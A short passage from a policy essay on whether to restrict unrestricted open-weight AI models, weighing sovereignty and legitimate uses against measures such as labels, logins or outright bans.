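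Sovereignty matters to governments and businesses as well as to individuals. An organisation that runs a model on its own computers can keep using it if a foreign company raises its prices, changes its rules or loses permission to export. The House chairmen raise a similar concern about American dependence on Chinese models. For most organisations, though, an ordinary open-weight model provides this independence. They need an unrestricted one only when their work involves requests that the developer blocked, such as analysing extremist propaganda or testing an attack on their own network.

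These objections are strongest against limits on publishing general-purpose weights and weak against removing a tool made to undress a particular person. Unrestricted text models are in between. With labels, logins and less prominent listings, legitimate users would lose some time and some privacy. A complete ban would burden them more, and the most popular models would still circulate.
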